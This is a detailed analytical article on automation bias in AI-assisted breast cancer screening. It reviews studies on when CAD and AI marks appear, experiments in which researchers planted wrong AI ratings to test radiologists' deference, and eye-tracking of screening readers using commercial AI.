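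The researchers concluded that oversights were uncommon, but these readers had unusual reasons to be thorough. They knew roughly how many cases were abnormal and had been told to mark at least one finding in every case that wasn't obviously normal. Some also clicked freely. One radiologist opened 444 of the 587 stored regions, while another opened only 176. A reader who clicks on nearly everything will overlook little, but will also see most of the false marks the design is supposed to hide.

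Samulski and colleagues suggested adding a final step that would display ordinary marks on the most suspicious regions the reader had not queried. This would recover some overlooked cancers, but readers would again have a reason to leave part of the search to the software.

### Clicks that bring up no mark

Missing an unmarked cancer is a larger worry when the reader does click. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow may query it, see no mark, and dismiss a cancer. The early labels told users not to dismiss a finding just because it was unmarked. The Nijmegen system, however, is meant to influence that decision, and its low threshold makes a blank response more reassuring.

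On average, readers may be right to take some reassurance when the software leaves a finding unmarked. The last column of the table above comes from a formula that averaged the reader's score with the software's, counting the software's score as zero if it had found nothing. The formula therefore lowered the score of every unmarked finding, but it still raised sensitivity to 32.9%. For the radiologists, it did slightly better than they did when using the system themselves.

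That average could still include a loss on cancers the software missed. It missed seven of the 40, and Samulski and colleagues did not report results for those seven separately. If readers had found two of the seven unaided but dismissed both after a click showed no mark, overall sensitivity would have fallen by 5 percentage points, and gains on the other 33 could easily have offset that.

The students in Drew's study, who saw the software's result only after selecting a region, missed no more unmarked targets than they did unaided. But they were looking for a letter T, which is easier to identify with certainty than a faint cancer, so they probably had less need for the software's result than a radiologist would.

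### Volunteers who searched first

Kunar's group at Warwick tested the timing of marks in two experiments published in 2022, each with 20 volunteers. Cancers appeared on 10% of the mammograms, and the mix of correct, misplaced and missing boxes was the same as in the group's earlier work.

In the first experiment, the boxes were either on screen from the start or optional. When they were optional, volunteers decided whether a cancer was present, then chose whether to check the software's result. Checking displayed any box on the image, unlike in Nijmegen, where a click revealed only what was at that spot. Volunteers checked on 34% of images, and hardly more often when there was a cancer. With optional boxes, they missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were there from the start, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). The drop in false alarms seems to have come from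 not looking at the boxes, because it disappeared on the images where volunteers checked.

In the second experiment, volunteers had to make the check. They searched and gave an answer, then saw any box and answered again. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes were shown from the start. False alarms did not differ significantly.

The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. On images with no box, searching first made no significant difference. Volunteers missed more of the cancers inside a box when it appeared after their search (11%) than when it was there from the start (6%). The researchers suggest that people who had already answered "absent" were reluctant to change their minds.

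Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what share of cancers the software marks. The published averages imply that searching first reduced misses of cancers outside a box or on images with no box by about 15 or 28 percentage points, depending on whether the averages weight the three kinds of cancer equally or by number. Misses of boxed cancers rose by 5 points. If people reacted the same way to better software, the gains and losses would cancel out when it marked between 74% and 85% of cancers. Above that range, volunteers would miss fewer cancers overall if they saw the marks from the start. Current AI products can exceed that range, so the overall advantage in this experiment may not carry over to them, even if searching first still protects women whose cancers are unmarked.

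The scoring also leaves some doubt about the gain. The researchers again used case scoring, which credited volunteers with finding a cancer they had overlooked if a misplaced box led them to change their answer. The researchers thought something like this had happened, since volunteers spent only about half a second on the second look, too little for a thorough new search. But misplaced boxes caused about as many false alarms on normal images with either timing, so such lucky answers probably do not explain the whole difference.

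### Making the first search a real one

A workstation can require a decision before it shows any marks, but it cannot make the reader search the image carefully. In the first Warwick experiment, about 14% of responses came within a fifth of a second, too fast for a real search. The researchers discarded them and urged the next group to take their time. Radiologists are probably more careful than these participants, though they work under time pressure.

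Readers might also search less thoroughly if they know marks will follow. Du-Crow and colleagues found signs of this in a 2019 eye-tracking study, in which people covered less of the image on a first look before marks appeared than when they expected no marks. Kunar's group took their results as evidence against this "safety net" problem. But they compared searching first only with having boxes from the start, not with searching without boxes at all, so a first search could still be worse than an unaided one.

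Showing the marks only to later readers can protect the first search. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a British study in which two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's regions displayed. Because the original readers never saw the marks, the absence of a mark could not lead them to dismiss a shadow. They could still have been less careful because they knew there would be a further check, and the arrangement takes up the time of several experienced people.

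Radiologists in a survey covered by AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* preferred AI marks to appear at the end of the image sequence, after their own review. In a large American trial, by contrast, the first image radiologists see on opening an AI-assisted examination is a one-page report that includes the examination's overall risk, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*.

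*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists immediately with showing it after they had made a provisional decision. The paper concluded that AI may help most when it disrupts the reader's thinking as little as possible.

### Timing studies with current AI

Most of the direct comparisons used older software or simulated marks. In July 2025 the Nijmegen group said it was running new reader studies with current AI, comparing output shown as soon as a case opens with output shown on request, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). Jessie Gommers, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnie in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* that the studies include eye tracking. This could show whether readers who have to ask for marks search more of the breast. The group does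 not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

Radiologists who see AI output from the start do not always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists reviewed the annotations of a first reader, which was either an AI product or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But that figure combines dismissing false marks, which radiologists have long been good at, with adding cancers that the first reader had left unmarked.

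The Nijmegen group is also working on ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that readers would see its output only when it is likely to help. This could address a problem that changing when marks appear does not solve: a missing mark looks the same whether the software is confident or very uncertain. Allegretto (2025) reported in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that, in related work by Sarah Verboom, also at Nijmegen, radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was less certain about. A warning of uncertainty would therefore tend to appear on the cases where readers most need to search for themselves.

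*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system of this type that researchers presented at that year's RSNA radiology conference. The system gives readers information about how reliable the AI's interpretation is. The researchers reported a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value (the share of examinations classed as negative that were free of cancer) of 94.6%. In ordinary screening, calling every woman clear would give a negative predictive value above 99%, so the test cases must have included far more cancers than usual. Neither figure measures whether a warning makes readers less likely to dismiss an unmarked cancer.

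## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI suggestions

Many current AI products rate the whole examination as well as marking places on it. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at the spot, but a rating is an opinion on the same question the radiologist has to answer. To test how readily radiologists follow incorrect ratings, researchers have given them advice from a fictitious AI and deliberately included errors.

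The two main experiments used the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard scale for reporting mammograms.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Repeat imaging after a short interval |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy |

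Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images, and category 6 means that a biopsy has already proved cancer. A woman with cancer still gets a biopsy if the radiologist chooses 4 instead of 5, but she waits months if the radiologist chooses 3 and returns to routine screening if the radiologist chooses 2.

### Twelve planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group of radiologists.

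| Group | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in all three groups when the AI suggestion was wrong. The groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about twice as often as the others, but they still chose the wrong one more than half the time.

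The researchers acknowledged that they did not compare these results with reading without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. The 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. The very experienced group may have been better at resisting the AI, or just better at rating those 12 mammograms.

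The planted errors were also far more common than errors in clinical systems, and no patient's care depended on the answers, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in screening.

The effect may not be specific to computers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice impaired doctors' diagnoses about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists overturned an AI's wrong opinions more readily than a person's, but they were still less accurate overall when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%).

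### Suggestions that were too low

A wrong category tests whether radiologists defer to the software's judgement. It cannot show whether marks draw their eyes away from the rest of the breast, because the advice concerns the examination as a whole. (Dratsch's system could also display a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, so its advice was not entirely without locations.)

A suggested category that is too high resembles a false mark and can lead to an unnecessary recall. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists followed such suggestions most often, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the more experienced groups. A category that is too low resembles a missing mark but is more forceful, because it makes explicit the low suspicion that a missing mark only implies.

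In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) offered 92 radiologists AI suggestions for 15 mammograms. The radiologists, two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe, rated each breast separately. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were right, four were deliberately too low and four were deliberately too high. Six of the wrong suggestions were off by one category, and the other two were off by two categories. The radiologists had to click to see a suggestion, and did so for 84% of the mammograms.

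Radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. When the suggestion was too low, 73% of their ratings were also too low. When it was too high, 58% were too high. Radiologists may be more easily swayed by suggestions that are too low, but with four wrong suggestions of each kind, the difference could come from a single breast for which they mostly did not follow the too-high suggestion.

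Based on the published percentages, about 18% of the ratings that radiologists gave without opening the suggestion were too low and 21% were too high. These figures are only a rough baseline, because radiologists chose when to skip the suggestion, and a breast with only a benign finding can hardly be rated too low. Still, the gap between 18% and 73% is large enough that the suggestions probably caused much of it. The correct category came from clinical reports and a further expert reading, not from whether the woman had cancer, so a low rating was not necessarily a missed cancer.

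Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, reported results for malignant cases separately. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read written descriptions of 15 invented patients, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw one version, assigned at random. The table shows how often the residents recommended the right next step.

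| Residents | Cancer, reasonable estimate | Cancer, estimate too low | Benign, reasonable estimate | Benign, estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 92% | 48% | 76% | 48% |
| Years 4–5 | 88% | 96% | 92% | 92% |

A low estimate can evidently persuade an inexperienced doctor to dismiss a cancer even when its features have been described to them. The same cases appeared with both kinds of estimate, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the junior residents' fall from 92% to 48%. Careless searching cannot explain it either, because the residents read a description of the findings and had no image to search. However, each percentage comes from only 25 answers. Again, nobody judged the cases without an estimate, so part of the fall may exist because reasonable estimates improved the residents' answers.

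Reassurance may also affect radiologists without changing the category they choose. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they revised readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An AI that misses the same cancer as the reader could therefore make the reader more confident in a wrong answer, and an experiment that counts only changed categories would not detect this.

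### Explanations and warnings

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested several safeguards: showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment tested explanations and warnings by randomly assigning the radiologists to seven groups. One group saw only the AI's suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a bar chart of features that supposedly influenced the AI, such as a mass's shape and the woman's age. The other four groups had both explanations. Before starting, one of these groups watched a video about AI's strengths, one watched a video about its pitfalls, one watched a video about both, and one watched no video. Errors did not differ significantly between the explanation groups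 or between the video groups.

Radiologists looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the experiment barely tested its effect. They opened the heatmap in 83% of cases, but a heatmap shows where the AI supposedly found something, which is little help in deciding whether the finding is a 3 or a 4. With about 13 radiologists per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

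Another problem is that the researchers seem to have let ratings that were too high cancel out ratings that were too low when they averaged the errors. More than a third of all ratings were wrong, but the average error was only 0.05 categories for radiologists with little experience of AI and 0.06 for those with more, which is possible only if errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The eight planted errors also balanced exactly, so a group that followed all of them would have the same average error as a group that followed none, if their other ratings were alike. If the researchers compared the explanation and video groups in this way, they could have missed even a large benefit.

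A warning that only makes radiologists more sceptical could do harm. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, participants were wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with the AI. Overall, 64% of their ratings were correct, compared with the 73% they would have achieved by copying every suggestion. They needed a way to tell which suggestions to doubt. Extra time may help, since correct ratings given despite a wrong suggestion took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for all ratings.

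One way to help radiologists decide when to doubt the AI is to show them how certain it is. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not improve accuracy, but a heatmap with a certainty rating raised it by 2.8%. The AI's certainty was also the strongest influence on whether participants changed their diagnosis. Showing the rating is useful if the AI's certainty tends to be low when it is wrong, but radiologists could more easily dismiss a cancer that the AI rates as benign with high certainty.

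Training has not reliably solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given advice without planted errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a study of lung nodules, the type of introductory tutorial did not significantly affect radiologists' assessments. Strong warnings also did little to help the Warwick volunteers when cancers were rare.

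### How far experience protects readers

Experience offered partial protection in Dratsch's experiment and seemingly complete protection among the senior residents in 2026. It also appeared to help outside mammography. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 cases with and without AI, a comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacked. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, the share of cases rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Because these errors were false alarms, the result does not show that experience protects against false reassurance.

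*Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, an experiment with pathology experts, also found that those with more professional experience relied less on AI, and that participants relied on it more under time pressure. Rezazade Mehrizi's group found no significant difference by experience, but the same cancelling of errors may have affected that comparison.

The senior residents probably found the wrong estimates easy to spot because they plainly contradicted the written findings. They gave those estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among junior residents. With a faint cancer on a mammogram, there is no such contradiction to notice. In the British trial of older CAD, the most skilled readers' performance on difficult cancers seemed to fall the most. When a commercial AI missed real cancers, screening readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect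 AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Experience may help readers reject advice that conflicts with what they can clearly see, but help much less when they are unsure what they are seeing.

### Turning a CAD result into a chance of cancer

To weigh the software's result properly, a radiologist needs to know roughly how much it changes the chance of cancer. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), Branch, Williams and colleagues tested whether radiologists could judge this, without showing them any mammograms. They told 28 radiologists how common cancer was in a group of women, how often the software detected it, how often it raised a false alarm and whether it had called one woman's mammogram positive or negative. The radiologists then used a slider to estimate the chance that she had cancer.

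The correct answer after a negative result is

chance of cancer = *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)],

where *p* is the share of women with cancer, *h* is the software's sensitivity and *f* is the share of cancer-free mammograms it calls positive.

Across positive and negative results, the radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by an average of 30 percentage points. They overestimated it even when the software had called the mammogram negative and never missed a cancer, which makes the correct answer zero. These overestimates do not establish that the radiologists trusted negative results too little, because most of the correct answers were close to zero, where a careless or uncertain answer can err only upwards. The radiologists also never gave an estimate without the software's result, so the study cannot show how much a negative result reassured them.

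Radiologists took the false-alarm rate into account after a positive result but ignored it after a negative one. Under the formula, the rate matters in both cases, though Branch and colleagues see some intuitive logic in ignoring it after a negative result, since a false alarm seems irrelevant when there was no alarm. If 5% of women have cancer and the software detects 95% of cancers, a negative result lowers the chance of cancer to 0.3% when the false-alarm rate is 5%, but leaves it at 5% when the false-alarm rate is 95%. A radiologist who ignores this difference could be too reassured by a negative result from software that marks nearly everyone.

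The researchers also tested 25 non-professional volunteers, whose estimates were 37 points too high on average. In separate trials, these volunteers chose to recall women 83% of the time after a positive result and 38% after a negative one, and often recalled women whose chance of cancer was zero. The radiologists made no recall decisions, and only three of them specialised in mammography, so it is uncertain whether screening readers would behave similarly.

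Branch and colleagues suggest that software should display the chance of cancer for each mammogram. Radiologists would not have to calculate it themselves, but the figure would not account for anything suspicious they had already noticed.

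## Eye-tracking of radiologists using current AI

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can change a radiologist's decision, but they don't show whether the radiologist also looked at the images less carefully. Two research groups have tracked the eyes of screening readers using commercial AI. In Nijmegen, the AI didn't rate any of the cancers as low risk, and radiologists were more accurate with it while looking at less of the breast. In Nottingham, researchers chose cases so that the AI missed a third of the cancers, and readers did much worse on those cancers with the AI than without it.

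### Less of the breast and more of the lesion

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues asked 12 Dutch screening radiologists to read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without Transpara 2.1. When they opened an examination with the AI, the radiologists immediately saw its risk category for the whole examination, and they could click a button to display marks with scores. Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), includes the study and gives the detailed results.

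| Average | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (p = 0.06) |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |

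The researchers measured the share of the breast that radiologists looked at by drawing a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle around each point where the eye paused and adding up the area inside the circles. The percentages are low partly because the monitor was large and showed all four images at once.

Radiologists using AI did not look at the cancer any sooner, but they looked at it for longer. They missed a cancer 115 times in 900 readings with AI, compared with 165 without it. Based on the published percentages, the number of cancers they never looked at fell from about 21 to 10, and the number they looked at for a second or less fell from about 50 to 24. The number they looked at for longer but still did not recall fell only from about 94 to 81, so these cancers made up a larger share of the misses with AI (71%, up from 57%). The changes in the shares of the three kinds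 of miss could be due to chance.

Ten of the 12 radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI, but this was not associated with finding fewer cancers. The two whose coverage fell most recalled 10 and 11 more of the 75 cancers with AI than without it. Across all 12, the correlation between the change in coverage and the change in sensitivity was only about 0.1.

With AI, the radiologists spent less time on examinations it rated low risk (20.1 seconds, down from 25.1) and more on those it rated medium-high (47.2 seconds, up from 36.7). They seem to have used the ratings to decide where to spend their time. The session with AI always came last, and the radiologists had already read the same mammograms three times for an earlier study of reading order, so familiarity alone might have shortened their search. But familiarity would not easily explain why they spent less time on one group and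 more on the other.

CAD marks do not always narrow a radiologist's search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that radiologists who saw marks from the start took longer and looked at more of the lungs.

### Why a narrower search can pay

A radiologist with half a minute per examination has to choose where to look. Suppose that the AI marks 90% of cancers and that its marks cover 5% of all breast tissue (an invented figure). A patch of marked tissue is then about 170 times as likely to contain cancer as an unmarked patch of the same size, so moving a few seconds of attention from unmarked to marked tissue will, on average, help the radiologist find more cancers.

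The average includes women who are affected in opposite ways when radiologists spend more time on AI marks and less on the rest of the breast. If the AI has marked the cancer, looking less at the rest of the breast does no harm, and the extra time on the mark may lead to a recall. If the AI has not marked the cancer, the radiologist spends less time on the area that contains it. Radiologists cannot tell which of these cases they are reading, so the habit is efficient across a day's work but still harms a few of the women.

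How efficient it looks in an experiment therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the Dutch test set, the AI alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, higher than that of the radiologists using it. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard, wrote in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie that the readers apparently "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation". That is fair for those 150 mammograms, but when an AI misses almost nothing, readers who defer to it will do well whatever led them to defer.

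### A test set with almost no AI misses

None of the 75 cancers was in an examination that the AI rated low risk, so the study could not test how readers respond when a woman has cancer and the AI finds nothing. Gommers and colleagues warned that readers who look at less of the breast could be more likely to miss such cancers.

The closest substitute is a set of four cancers that the AI rated only as intermediate risk. Radiologists recalled them in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. This small drop came from one woman with an ill-defined mass in her left breast, whom eight of the 12 radiologists recalled without AI and four recalled with it. Together, the other three cancers were recalled slightly more often with AI.

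In the examinations that the AI rated low risk, radiologists wrongly recalled healthy women 35 times in 564 readings without AI and 10 times with it. Gommers told RSNA that a low score "likely reassured radiologists", which let them move quickly through clearly normal cases. This reassurance was helpful because all the women in this group were healthy, but the same response to a cancer that the AI had rated low risk would lead radiologists to miss it.

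Radiologists may also have shortened their own search because the marks were a click away. They looked at 7.5% of the breast before displaying the marks and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers interprets this drop as a sign that they searched as usual until they clicked, but 7.5% is about a third less than the 11.1% they looked at when they read without AI. The comparison with reading without AI is rough, since radiologists chose when to click, and a reader without AI may use the last part of the search to recheck areas already noticed.

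### Fourteen cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), at the University of Nottingham, filled the test set for *Automation bias in action* with the AI errors that the Dutch set lacked. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI, a Lunit product, scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked any that scored 10 or more.

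The AI had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed the other 14. It had also falsely marked 14 of the 20 normal cases.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, 14 missed cancers | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, 14 falsely marked normal cases | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation, falsely marked normal cases | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

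All four changes were statistically significant, but press reports disagree about the last one. AuntMinnie reported shorter fixations on the cancers the AI had missed, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the normal cases the AI had falsely marked. A passage from the full paper, quoted by Hall, supports the abstract's version, describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. So readers fixated less often on the missed cancers, but there is no reported change in how long each fixation lasted.

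AuntMinnie reports a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If they compared each reader's sensitivity with and without the AI, 0.002 is the smallest p-value possible with ten readers, and it means that all ten did worse with the AI.

The test provides much less evidence about whether another 14 cancers would give the same result. If the loss varied among cancers with a standard deviation of 30 points, having only 14 would add a margin of error of about ±16 points. There would still be a loss, but it could be half as large. The abstract also does not report separate results for cancers with no marks and cancers with marks only in the wrong place, although the two had different effects in some older experiments.

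Regression towards the mean should not have lowered the second result, because the researchers chose the 14 cancers based on what the AI had done, not on how these readers had scored on them.

### A large fall in sensitivity and a small change in gaze

Taib and colleagues, as quoted by Hall, interpret the gaze data as a sign of reduced search effort "leading to undetected lesions". Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking "explained the mechanism" and that "the visual search itself contracted".

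The data give that account little support. Fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a drop of about 6%, or one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading. If a reader's chance of finding a cancer fell in proportion, sensitivity would go from 71% to about 66%, but the observed figure was 39%. Even if readers had cut their search as much as the Dutch radiologists did, with 14% less coverage overall or 20% less time on low-risk examinations, sensitivity would by the same reasoning have fallen only to 61% or 57%.

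Real searches are not proportional, because readers usually look at the most suspicious places first. The pauses they skip at the end should therefore matter less than the average pause. But the cancers that AI misses may be the ones that need a last, slow look.

The measure is also limited because it counts pauses without recording whether any of them fell on the cancer. It also seems to leave out most of what the eyes were doing, because 0.47 pauses a second, each lasting about half a second, fill only a quarter of the reading time. The Dutch radiologists, reading without AI in the earlier study, typically paused about 1.9 times a second. The Nottingham researchers may have counted only longer pauses, in which case their figures would not include a brief glance at a cancer.

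Fewer recalls could also be the cause of fewer pauses rather than the result, even if every reader's first search was just as thorough. A reader who finds something suspicious goes back to it, compares it with the other view and the other breast, and marks it for recall, while a reader who dismisses it moves on. In the Dutch data, radiologists generally took longer over an examination when they switched from no recall to recall, and took less time or about the same when they switched from recall to no recall.

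On balance, the results suggest that radiologists dismissed the missed cancers rather than failed to look at them, but the evidence is not conclusive. In the Dutch study, radiologists had also looked at most of the cancers they missed for more than a second. Settling the question for the Nottingham cancers would require data on how many of the 14 each reader looked at in each round, and for how long.

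### Stricter with everyone or only with unmarked cancers

With AI, readers in Nottingham became less willing to recall women, whether or not they had cancer. The median reader recalled 11 of the 14 falsely marked normal cases without AI, and eight or nine with it. Hall's summary describes readers as "maintaining good specificity" despite the false marks, but they still recalled about 60% of these healthy women. The false recall rate had improved from a very high level in the first round, when readers without AI recalled these normal cases (79%) more often than the cancers the AI missed (71%).

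Perhaps the readers applied a stricter threshold to all cases the second time. In the bell-curve model, a threshold strict enough to reduce recalls of the normal cases from 79% to 61% would also reduce recalls of the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. That would explain about 20 points of the 32-point drop in recalls of the missed cancers. The other 12 or so would need another explanation, such as the missing marks.

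A general shift like this could have nothing to do with AI. The session with AI always came second, and readers may have decided after the first that they had been recalling too many women.

The AI's low scores could also have caused the drop on normal cases by reassuring readers, as small marks could have done in Gilbert and colleagues' study. AuntMinnie reproduces one healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers recalled her without AI, and two did with it. A reader already worried about those areas might well take a score of 35 out of 100 as a reason to dismiss them.

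Readers' sensitivity for the 26 correctly marked cancers could help distinguish between these explanations, but the abstract does not report it. If readers had recalled 90% of these cancers unaided, the general shift in threshold described above would lower that to about 78%, unless the marks offset the drop. If sensitivity stayed the same or rose, that would suggest that readers had become stricter only where the AI's output gave them a reason.

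The researchers reported that gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. This is an indirect clue that boredom or familiarity did not make readers look less in the second round, because either should also have reduced how much they looked at the 26 marked cancers. However, correct marks could have drawn enough extra attention to hide that effect.

### Nine cancers without marks in Nijmegen

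The Nijmegen group published a first comparison of when to display AI marks in a 2026 conference paper, which Gommers includes in the thesis. It is directly relevant to the question of thresholds because it reports all four kinds of case and the order of the sessions was random. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms three times: without AI, with marks shown on request, and with marks shown from the start. In both AI conditions, they could see the AI's overall risk category from the start. The researchers deliberately included many examinations that the AI had got wrong.

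The published percentages imply that nine of the 75 cancers had no marks. The table shows how often radiologists recalled each group.

| Examinations | Number | No AI | Marks on request | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, with marks | 66 | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| No cancer, with marks | 39 | 39.9% | 43.3% | 42.7% |
| No cancer, no marks | 36 | 11.7% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

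(The first row may include a few cancers where the mark was in the wrong place, since the researchers sorted examinations by their highest score.)

With AI, radiologists recalled slightly more women whose examinations had marks, whether or not they had cancer, and about half as many healthy women whose examinations had no marks. Recalls of unmarked cancers also fell, from 22 of 81 readings without AI to 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks from the start. Neither fall was statistically significant by the researchers' strict standard, which is unsurprising with nine cancers.

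The radiologists' suspicion ratings provide a better-supported result. On the 48 examinations that the AI got wrong, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with marks from the start, both significant falls. An area below 0.5 means that radiologists usually rated the falsely marked healthy women as more suspicious than the women with unmarked cancers. They did this even without AI, but more often with it. If the AI had only made them stricter about every examination, the area would not have changed, so it must have pulled their ratings towards its own errors.

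Two explanations for why radiologists missed unmarked cancers fit the recall figures about equally well. If radiologists required stronger evidence for recall when the AI found nothing, raising their threshold enough to cut false recalls from 11.7% to 5.6% would also cut sensitivity from 27% to about 16%. If they skipped the search in about half of the unmarked examinations, both rates would halve, and sensitivity would fall to 13%. The observed figures were 20% and 12%.

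The reading times make an extreme version of the second account hard to believe. Radiologists averaged 32 seconds per examination without AI and 35 seconds with it. The thesis does not give separate times for unmarked examinations, but in the group's earlier study, the time spent on low-risk examinations fell by a fifth rather than by half.

A camera tracked the radiologists' eyes in all three sessions, and Gommers and colleagues plan to analyse the recordings next. The analysis would include both cancers with no marks and a record of whether radiologists looked at them, while the two other studies each have only one of these.

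### How much a loss like this would matter in screening

The Nottingham test set contained far more AI misses than a screening clinic would see. The AI missed 35% of the cancers, so by the net-effect formula, readers would have had to gain 17 points on the marked cancers to break even. The table gives the gain needed at lower miss rates.

| Loss on unmarked cancers | AI misses 3% | AI misses 10% | AI misses 20% |
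|---|---|---|---|
| 32 points (Nottingham) | 1.0 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 15 points (Nijmegen, marks from the start) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 7 points (Nijmegen, marks on request) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

If 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and an AI misses 10% of cancers, it will miss eight. If readers responded as they did in Nottingham, they would recall about three of those eight women instead of about six. If they also detected 3.6 percentage points more of the other 72 cancers, they would find two or three more, which would cancel the loss in the total.

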